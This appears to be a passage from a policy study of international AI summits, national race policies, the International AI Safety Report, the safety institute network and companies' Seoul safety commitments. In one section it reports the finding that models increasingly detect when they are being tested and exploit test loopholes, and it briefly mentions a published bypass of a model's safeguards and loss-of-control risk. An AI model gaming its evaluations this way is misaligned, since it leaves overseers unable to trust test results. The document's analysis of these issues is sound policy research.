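The American action plan of July 2025 was already under way when Vance spoke at the Paris summit. He said officials were developing it under the president's recent order. That order, signed nineteen days before the speech, gave them 180 days to produce the plan, and the White House published it on day 181. The summit therefore did not prompt the plan or determine its timing, although arguments there might have affected some of its contents.

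Not all of Vance's critics at the summit objected to the idea of a national lead. Adamson and Madhani reported for the Associated Press that Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on AI's risks and economic effects, but also on "the need for democracies to keep the lead". So in early 2025 a prominent safety advocate could ask governments to put racing on a summit's agenda and present this as part of taking the technology seriously.

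China's July 2025 plan differs from the American one in calling for cooperation on AI governance and help for developing countries. China released it three days after "Winning the Race", at the World AI Conference it holds in Shanghai every summer. China may have wanted the contrast with Washington, but the conference was a natural place to publish the plan anyway.

### Why hosts announce investment at their own summits

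A government that hosts a summit has foreign leaders, investors and journalists in one city for a few days, so it has good reason to save its announcements for that week. The Paris organizers hoped their summit would increase investment in European AI, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

The French announcements began before the delegates arrived. On 6 February 2025, Macron's office said the United Arab Emirates would invest billions of euros in an AI campus in France as part of a wider agreement between the two countries (AFP, *UAE to invest billions of euros in France*, 2025). TechCrunch put the Emirati pledge at €30–50 billion and also counted €20 billion from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield, €10 billion from the French public investment bank and €3 billion from the telecoms company Iliad. Foreign investors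 had therefore pledged a large part of the money for France's answer to Stargate.

Evertiq's *Stargate on the Seine* describes these as plans for "the coming years". Investors and officials must have begun negotiating some of them well before the summit, and before France had a final text to endorse.

The Indian figures are even harder to interpret. Nolan suggests that India's own conglomerates probably account for much of the $200 billion that the electronics minister expected within two years. But the $110 billion from Reliance, one of the largest, is spread over seven years, and Adani's $100 billion runs until 2035. If both companies spent evenly, together they would supply only about $50 billion in the first two years. Microsoft's pledge of $50 billion for developing countries by 2030 also built on $17.5 billion it had promised India the year before.

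Visiting officials also announce national policies at summits. In New Delhi, Kratsios presented a programme to bring foreign companies into American AI exports, new financing for developing countries that buy American technology, and a branch of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers abroad. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described these measures as help for allies. They would also leave more countries dependent on American suppliers, which is one way to hold a lead.

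On the sidelines of the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and manufacturing that aims to counter Chinese AI efforts. Britain and South Korea were already members, Nolan reports, so three of the four countries that have hosted AI summits now belong to it. China endorsed the New Delhi declaration anyway. Evidently neither side thought a cooperative declaration ruled out joining a competing bloc in the same week.

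The timing of these announcements is therefore weak evidence of whether declarations cause national policies. A summit may still bring investments forward, or attract some that would have gone to another country. But a trade fair could do the same without producing a declaration, and Nolan reports that the New Delhi summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

An official text about trustworthy AI could make a trade fair look more respectable, as people who hold the cover view might argue, especially if the host wants both foreign investors and a reputation for responsibility. To support this, they would need an investor or official who said the declaration had made a deal easier to approve, but the accounts of these deals mention population, energy and Stargate instead.

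### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, someone published a way around its safeguards the next day. On 12 June, the American government ordered the company to stop all foreigners from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not easily check nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone.

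Stanciuc reports that this was, "by several accounts", the first export control on particular AI models. Earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware. Under this one, the government could cut off both allies' and rivals' access to a finished product within hours.

The government said it was concerned about security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the evidence, arguing that the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set out in law. It also said that Britain's AI safety institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The institute dates from the Bletchley period, but Anthropic's description of the order mentions no exception for British users.

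It is debatable whether the directive was a race policy. Its ban by nationality suggests that it was, because it treated an ally's citizens as a greater danger than Americans, and a government worried only about misuse would have reason to worry about American users too. But American export law already counts sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so officials in a hurry may have banned foreigners because they already had the legal power to do so.

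The government restored access in a way that served both safety and national advantage. It first let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos while foreign customers waited, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, as The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic said it would give federal authorities early access to future frontier models for testing. Bove reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the aim of the negotiations as "alignment" with American interests.

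Macron, who was hosting that month's G7 summit, criticized the directive as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also called it a "good thing" that American officials had recognized the danger of frontier models. He asked the United States to share them with other democracies, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their models could disappear so suddenly. France would increase funding for its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

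Macron's criticism shows that an openly national AI policy could still lose a government some goodwill in 2026, which is some evidence against the claim that racing had become fully acceptable. But his complaint was much narrower than an objection to racing. He objected to the United States keeping the technology from its allies, did not ask it to stop trying to lead, and agreed that democracies should keep advanced systems away from authoritarian governments.

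The episode also shows how one country's control can push another to compete. Nolan reported that at the New Delhi summit, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argued that every government and hospital needed control of "the turn-on and turn-off button" for its AI. Kratsios told the same audience that American companies could build independent infrastructure for other countries: "They build it; it's yours." Four months later, the directive made Mensch's warning look sensible and strengthened the case for French spending.

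In the remarks that Newsday reports, Macron appealed to commercial interests and to partnership between democracies, and did not quote the text that the United States had just endorsed in New Delhi. That text favoured wider access to AI, and anyone who thinks governments can be held to their declarations might have expected him to quote it.

### Did the declarations, the rivalry or the models come first?

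The declarations could not have started the race, because China's plan came six years before Bletchley and the main American chip controls came a year before it. Both governments kept competing afterwards, but they were continuing what they had already begun. The declarations could still have enabled larger efforts in countries such as India and Britain, where those efforts came later. But the only evidence for this in the record is the order of events, and budgets, elections and foreign investors also explain those efforts.

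There is better evidence that national policies influenced the declarations. In March 2023, Britain published a white paper titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Seven months later, Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and drafted a declaration that repeated the term, asking countries to consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" rules.

American priorities may have had a similar effect on the New Delhi declaration, which left out terms the United States had disliked in Paris. The Paris statement is harder to attribute to American pressure, because French preferences are enough to explain it. A draft without the earlier warnings was circulating within ten days of Trump's inauguration, and France had already named its meeting the "Action Summit" the year before.

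New models could have caused both the policies and the declarations. Managers, a Tunisian business magazine, dates the wave of national AI spending to ChatGPT's release, which fits Britain well. Britain promised £900 million less than four months after the release, and the summit followed later that year, after public warnings from researchers. But the first American chip controls came in October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT, so they were not a reaction to its success.

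DeepSeek's R1 explains less about national race policies than its timing suggests. Britain published its action plan a week before R1 came out. Trump announced Stargate the day after R1's release, too soon to have planned a venture of that size in response. Vance may have been thinking of DeepSeek when he warned the Paris summit about cheap, subsidized technology from authoritarian states, but his examples were security cameras and 5G equipment. R1 could have had more influence on Trump's July action plan, which he ordered three days after the model came out.

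The June 2026 directive, which came three days after Fable 5's launch, is the clearest case of a model causing a policy. The launch is enough to explain it without a summit or election. The directive also suggests that as models become more capable, governments may react faster to particular ones, leaving less time for a declaration to influence the decision.

Governments' reactions to each other explain more of the record than any declaration. American fears of China's 2017 plan preceded the chip controls, Macron compared his package to Stargate, and he promised more French funding after the United States cut off access to Fable. Elections then changed how each country competed, as when Trump replaced Biden's safety order with one about leadership. This is close to what the sceptics expected. The summits could still have contributed a little, but evidence of that would have to appear in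 what officials said when asked for limits.

### Whether officials used the summits to resist limits

The second test of normalization is whether governments cite their participation in summits to deflect such requests. The American speeches in Paris and New Delhi contain no example. Both speakers argued openly against a focus on safety, and neither claimed that the summits had already dealt with safety.

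Vance mentioned the Bletchley summit only to say that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". His own reasons for resisting regulation were that it would protect established companies, discourage innovators and hold back a new industrial revolution. A politician using Bletchley to justify this position would have praised it as proof that governments were already managing the danger.

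A year later, Kratsios said that governments had moved from discussing AI safety to calling for action and then considering impact, which he called "clearly a positive development". He used this history of the summits to support a policy of faster adoption. In the same passage, he criticized the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear".

Kratsios did not use that contrast to deflect calls for UN rules, which would have meant telling the people who want them that the summits are the better place to discuss AI. He doubted that the changes in the summits' names were much more than "cosmetic", and he rejected global governance outright, so he had no reason to offer the summits as a substitute for it.

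The Lords exchange of June 2026 therefore comes closest to meeting the second test, but there too the minister did not use the summits to answer the request for binding rules. On this evidence, the United States does not meet the test. The evidence supports much weaker conclusions about Britain, India, China and the EU, whose ministers may have used the summits this way in parliamentary debates or talks with campaigners.

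## What happened to the safety report and the institute network after Paris

The summits also started work that continued between meetings. At Bletchley, governments backed a scientific report on the dangers of frontier AI. At Seoul, leaders agreed to cooperate on safety science through their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Both projects continued into 2026, after governments had dropped the original warnings from their declarations. The projects are meant to supply evidence that governments accept and tests that show when a model is dangerous, and anyone who wants to limit frontier AI will need both.

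### Who controls the safety report

The British government announced at Bletchley that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, would lead the report. All the countries at the summit welcomed the plan, according to a statement to the UK Parliament a week later. An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates followed, the first in October 2025, according to a wiki article titled *International AI Safety Report*. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit.

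Under the rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair chose the writers and made the final decisions on scope and content. Each country that attended Bletchley could nominate one adviser. The advisers commented on drafts but could not block them, and any who still disagreed could have their objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

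The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed much the same process and had more than 30 writers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose models it covers, were among the reviewers, but the writers decided what to change.

Some of the advisers also help to build AI. The UK government's July 2025 list of advisers, *International AI Safety Report*, includes the head of Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure and Sony's chief technology officer, whom Japan nominated. Other countries chose academics or their chief science advisers.

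Britain pays for the report. Its contract for the first edition, with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, was worth £200,000, according to the government's procurement site, Find a Tender. *International Resource* (2025), a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), puts the contract for the second at £720,000. The department did not invite other bids because it wanted the writers to be accountable to Bengio, whom a British minister had appointed. The £720,000 is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the £300 million that Britain budgeted for AI research computing at the time of Bletchley.

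In January 2025, DSIT said Britain would provide the report's secretariat until governments agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". A year later, the British institute and Mila were still running it. Countries around the world advise on the report, but it could end if one government stopped paying.

### What the report can tell governments

The 2024 rules required the report to be neutral on policy and make no recommendations, and the second edition makes none either. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report can explain this choice but can't advise governments whether to act early or wait.

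Even so, some of their findings matter for anyone drafting a limit. Bengio and colleagues found that testing models before release had become less reliable because models more often detected that they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests. A law that allowed the release of any model that passed a test could therefore permit the release of a dangerous one. They also reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

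The second edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI and quotes the Bletchley Declaration to explain that focus. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The report thus still covered the concerns raised at Bletchley while governments were removing them from the declarations.

In a foreword to the February 2026 edition of the safety report, India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called global frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature" and drew attention to "dangerous capability thresholds". The declaration that India published later that month mentioned neither risk nor thresholds. This looks like decoupling, although both texts are statements rather than actions. The safety report's readers got the warning, but governments could endorse the declaration without agreeing to the warning.

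The United States did not back the second edition. The July 2025 list named 30 countries, including the United States, whose nominee was a lawyer from the Commerce Department. The 2026 edition lists only the other 29. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions and then declined to support the final one. It is unclear whether they disliked the contents or wanted to stay out of international projects in general. Supporting it would not have committed them to much, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments behind it.

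American researchers still helped write the report, so the US refusal to back it probably hurt its diplomatic standing more than its science. The ban on recommendations was partly meant to let governments with different policies support the same evidence, but in 2026 it did not keep the support of the United States, which has the leading AI companies.

### The institute network and its joint tests

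Officials from nine countries and the European Commission held the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, according to *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network later met in Vancouver, in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in 2026, and its membership has not changed. Neither China nor India, the host of the latest summit, has ever been a member.

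The network's members originally wanted "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations", according to their mission statement, published by NIST, the American standards agency. In San Diego they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a focus on the science of measurement and argued that public trust was vital to AI adoption. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*.

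Members of the institute network have tested at least one model together. *Global Collaboration on AI Safety Launched with Inaugural Convening in San Francisco* (Werner, 2024, updated September 2025) reports that they presented early findings from a joint evaluation of the American company Meta's Llama 3.1 at the Paris summit. The article is not a strong source on the network, since the same update puts its membership at more than 25 institutes, while the British government counted ten three months later.

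Joint tests are useful because two institutes can get very different results from the same model. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 20 per cent of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 20 per cent, while one that allows five independent attempts and counts any success will record about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). If a law restricted models that scored above 50 per cent, the two institutes would disagree about whether it applied.

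The network has worked on this problem. In February 2026, its members set out the practices they agreed on for automated tests and the questions they had not settled in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the British institute, AISI. The American agency, NIST, announced the same work in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States was still taking part in the network around the time it declined to back the safety report.

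The first full guidance followed at the Seoul meeting, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes it. It is meant for independent evaluators and covers four subjects:

- how to define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks
- how to make results comparable, in both the settings used to run a model and the criteria used to score it
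- how to get the best performance out of a model, since a half-hearted test can miss a dangerous ability
- how to keep records and find errors

Individual institutes also published advice. Singapore's institute explained how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and software around the model. Canada's argued for openness about methods but wanted evaluators to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to start with the decision their work would inform and ask which results would change it.

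The network would struggle to answer the French question. Its guidance can help an evaluator measure how well a model performs a dangerous task, but the four subjects it covers don't include the level of performance at which a government should act. Ministers had promised those levels, called risk thresholds, at Seoul.

### New names for the British and American institutes

In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on", and that their work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech. After Bletchley, the government had described the institute differently, promising to explore all the risks of AI, "from social harms including bias and misinformation"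 to loss of control.

Kyle's priorities were serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and partnerships with defence and national security bodies. He gave no figures for staff or budget. In 2023, the government had wanted to make the institute's work "widely available", whereas Kyle said Britain would share its research with "our allies".

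His statement ended with an appeal to the democratic world to "maintain our leadership in AI". Less than two weeks after the government had refused to endorse the Paris statement, a British minister was giving keeping a lead as a reason for testing AI. He was speaking of a group of countries rather than Britain alone, but he plainly wanted those countries to stay ahead of others.

The institute continued to address the more speculative risks. Kyle cited the safety report's warning that danger could come from AI models themselves, as well as from people misusing them. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. Canada pledged $1 million to this $29 million programme, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The British change was therefore partly presentational, though the institute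 did drop social harms.

The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Its new work includes standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Brookings mentions these standards among the measures American officials presented in New Delhi, most of which promoted exports of American AI. Common standards could make agents more secure and American products easier to sell, so the new name fits a government that wants both.

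### A second scientific panel, at the UN

When Bengio's report was first announced, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) hoped the scientists working on it could become the first step towards a permanent organization. The UN has since created a similar organization through the Global Digital Compact, after an advisory body to the Secretary-General proposed it in 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the new organization's mandate.

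| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | Global Digital Compact, 2024 |
| People | Over 30 writers, with advisers from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 40 members with three-year terms |
| Who chooses them | The chair picks the writers; governments and organizations nominate the advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members; the General Assembly appoints them |
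| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Secretariat | British institute and Mila | UN |

Several people are involved in both the safety report and the panel. In March 2026, the panel's members elected Bengio as co-chair, together with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Balaraman Ravindran, India's adviser on the July 2025 list for the safety report, is also a member of the panel (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Amandeep Gill, the UN's adviser on the same list, coordinates the panel's secretariat. Mila reports that several people from its community contributed to the panel's first report.

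That preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. It covers subjects including the economy, human rights and democracy (UN News, 2026), most of them well outside the safety report's new scope. But the panel also warned that by the time evidence is clear enough to guide policy, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This closely resembles the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio's other team had described in February.

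Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second safety report to frontier AI, partly to complement the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which would cover AI as a whole. This division was already breaking down by September, when the panel devoted its first short brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), to loss of control.

The United Nations denies that the panel duplicates other work and says it fills a gap that "no existing body currently addresses". It contrasts the panel with "one-off reports", which is a poor description of a safety report that had already appeared in two full editions. Its argument about representation is stronger. Britain chose which countries to invite to Bletchley, and that list still determines which countries advise on the safety report, whereas every UN member has a vote on who joins the panel.

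The UN panel overlaps with the safety report and gives some of the same scientists a wider audience, but it has not absorbed the report, and the summits did not create the panel. Bengio addressed a Security Council meeting in September 2026 as the panel's co-chair, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Governments could eventually decide that they don't need both the panel and the report. The panel's future is not guaranteed either, because the General Assembly may reconsider its mandate in the session that begins in 2027.

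The United States opposes the panel more openly than it does the safety report. The General Assembly established the panel by consensus but appointed its members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. The Inquirer reported that the American delegate objected to how the UN had chosen the members and said her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

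Countries cede no authority over AI to the panel, which can't set or recommend rules. American officials may distrust the UN, but they may also expect an official scientific body to make limits on AI harder to refuse later. In the same month, they endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no specific warnings.

### Whether this work can support a limit

In 2026, China had an adviser on the safety report but did not belong to the institute network, while the United States belonged to the network but did not back the report. Neither project has the full support of both main rivals. This is a serious weakness if they are meant to stop a race, because tests by American allies are unlikely to convince Beijing that the United States is holding back. The network is better suited to helping its members enforce limits on companies at home.

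Government testing has already delayed one model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the American government wanted time to assess its capabilities. The public launch followed on 9 July. Better testing could support this kind of limit, but the request came from one government to a company in its own country, so the delay is much weaker evidence that the summits matter than that testing does.

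In April 2026, a British parliamentarian asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. According to Hansard, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who had written a foreword to the safety report in February, answered that Britain wanted rules for nearly all AI systems to apply where people use them. He said the British institute's role was to build "an evidence base of these risks" to inform government decisions.

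Narayan's answer comes closer to passing the second test of normalization than the House of Lords exchange did, because he responded to a question about a binding requirement by describing research that Britain had launched around the Bletchley summit. It still isn't a clear pass, because he was referring to a national institute rather than Britain's part in the summits, and a government that is collecting evidence may intend to use it. But the cover view becomes a better explanation of the government's conduct the longer it collects evidence without deciding what would justify a requirement.

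A Carnegie Endowment commentary lists the network and the UN panel among "real if incomplete achievements". That seems right about the technical work, which would take a long time to rebuild if governments suddenly wanted limits on AI. In November 2026, the signatories of the Paris declaration on AI safety, published by the Dutch government, recognized that the network could help make test results comparable. The network could become part of a limit only if at least one member wrote into law both a test and the result that would stop a release.

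## Whether the promises companies made at Seoul became obligations

At Seoul, governments put off deciding how dangerous a model must be before someone stops its release. Sixteen AI companies promised to decide this themselves in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024. The commitments are voluntary, like the governments' own declaration, but much more specific. Rules in the EU and California now cover many of the same subjects.

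### What the companies promised

AGORA's archived copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an update for new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

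Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and to check how close its models came to them. It would explain which safeguards would keep the risks below those thresholds. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep the risks that low. It would publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit. It also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing its models.

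The pledge to stop could be a deep commitment, as Downs and his co-authors use the term, because a company might have to give up a model it had spent heavily to build. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. The text also lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why.

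### How many companies published a framework

At most 12 of the 20 signatories met the deadline. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 frameworks in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. Ten came from the original 16 companies, although xAI had published only a draft. METR counted frameworks for managing severe risks, so it left out IBM, which had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax had published nothing that qualified.

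The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline, checking whether the original sixteen companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It found that ten had not, including Meta and xAI, although both had published frameworks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

The frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the field's immaturity can't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it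 would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development. These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice.

Most of the signatories that had fallen behind still did not publish frameworks. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight signatories without one, including all three Chinese signatories. Seventeen Chinese developers had meanwhile made similar promises within China, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to June 2026, graded seven of the Seoul signatories. Five had published frameworks, but Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not, two years after promising to.

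### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This is another stag hunt, with several players and little confidence that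 any of them will cooperate. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that a footnote had always let the company relax its safeguards in some circumstances. At first the footnote covered an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival, but the second version extended it to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. After some initial dismay, they conclude that it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise nobody will honour. They note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models. But they worry that other companies will use the change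 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

Anthropic followed the Seoul procedure for changing its approach, since it published its reasons at length. But its Seoul promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for competition, and a policy that makes restraint depend on rivals is hard to reconcile with that promise. Anthropic would actually break the promise only if it went ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold. In February, it presented the policy change as preparation for a situation that had not yet arisen.

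Other companies had made similar changes. Stelling and colleagues had already found several frameworks that measured risk relative to competitors. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted. Their grades are therefore opinions, but Anthropic's own public statements document its change. Anthropic revised its policy three more times by late May, and in July the institute was still asking it to restore the pledge.

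Anthropic (2026) also blamed politics, saying it had hoped governments would act as models became more dangerous, but the policy environment had "shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". A company has an interest in blaming governments for its own retreat. But if the explanation is even partly right, competition between states made the promise harder to keep, rather than the promise giving them cover to compete.

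### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The commitments have given critics more leverage than any of the governments' declarations have. On 25 March 2025, Google released its most capable model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without publishing any safety test results. It called the release "experimental", although anyone could use the model for free. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google may have violated its Seoul promises, and that the company would not say whether American or British government evaluators had received the model.

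Twenty-two days after the release, Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and how its developer tested it. On 28 April it added 17 pages of detail, which mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments. In the letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, they asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the governments and other outsiders who test each model and give the dates of testing (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

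The case against Google was good but not conclusive. In its background briefing, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI claimed only that Google had broken the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. Google said it had tested the model internally before releasing it, and the Seoul text sets no date for publishing results. PauseAI considered Google's silence about government testing an explicit breach. This charge is stronger because the companies had promised to explain this, although the text sets no deadline for the explanation either.

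Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the British AI Security Institute had tested the model. It also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release, and that other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had not told Fortune this in April. The pressure therefore led Google to disclose some of the missing information, which confirmed part of the complaint.

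Google did better with its next major release, Gemini 3. A comment on the blog thezvi noted that the company published safety results with the model instead of a month later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests by independent specialists, again without naming them. In December, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named the same three organizations and announced a wider research agreement with the institute. It did not mention the letter or give the testing dates requested in it.

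It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. The EU's obligations for providers of general-purpose models had taken effect in August 2025, the month of the letter, so Google had another reason to have its paperwork ready. The quick disclosure to TIME is better evidence of the letter's influence.

This is close to what Schimmelfennig called rhetorical entrapment, since Google answered its critics by insisting that it complied instead of denying that the standard mattered, though the concession came from a company. Google was also unusually exposed in Britain because its AI laboratory is headquartered in London. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had focused on Google for this reason. Other signatories had been just as slow. OpenAI published its safety report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July.

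### From promises to rules

Two sets of rules now require companies to have safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a code of practice. California's SB 53 applies directly to large frontier developers. The table compares the safety chapter of the EU code and SB 53 with the promises made at Seoul.

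| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by the Paris summit | Supply one to the EU's AI Office | Publish one that also covers models used inside the company |
| Thresholds | Company sets the level of intolerable risk | Company sets criteria for acceptable risk | Company describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy if safeguards can't keep risk below the threshold | Proceed only if the company judges the risks acceptable | No duty to stop |
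| Information about each model | Report capabilities and limitations, with no deadline | Report to the AI Office | Publish a report no later than release |
| Outside testers | Explain how, if at all, they take part | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | State how far they were involved |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
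| Enforcement | None | Code is optional, but the AI Act behind it is binding | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The promises about disclosure have become the most binding. Under SB 53, a large developer that released a new frontier model and published its safety results weeks later would be breaking the law, whereas Google could argue under the Seoul commitments that it was only late. The requirement to report incidents is new, since the companies promised at Seoul only to "work toward information sharing".

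Of the Seoul promises, the promise to stop has come least close to being a legal obligation. California's SB 53 leaves it out, and the EU code still lets the company judge first which risks are acceptable. SB 53 allows fines when a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The possibility of fines gives companies a reason to promise less in the documents the law covers. Anthropic handles such legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it could drop a pledge from its voluntary policy without necessarily violating that framework.

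Some companies also treated the Seoul commitments and the EU code differently. Meta joined the Seoul commitments but declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. Mistral signed the code but has not published the framework it promised at Seoul. That is compatible with the code, under which a company supplies its framework to officials.

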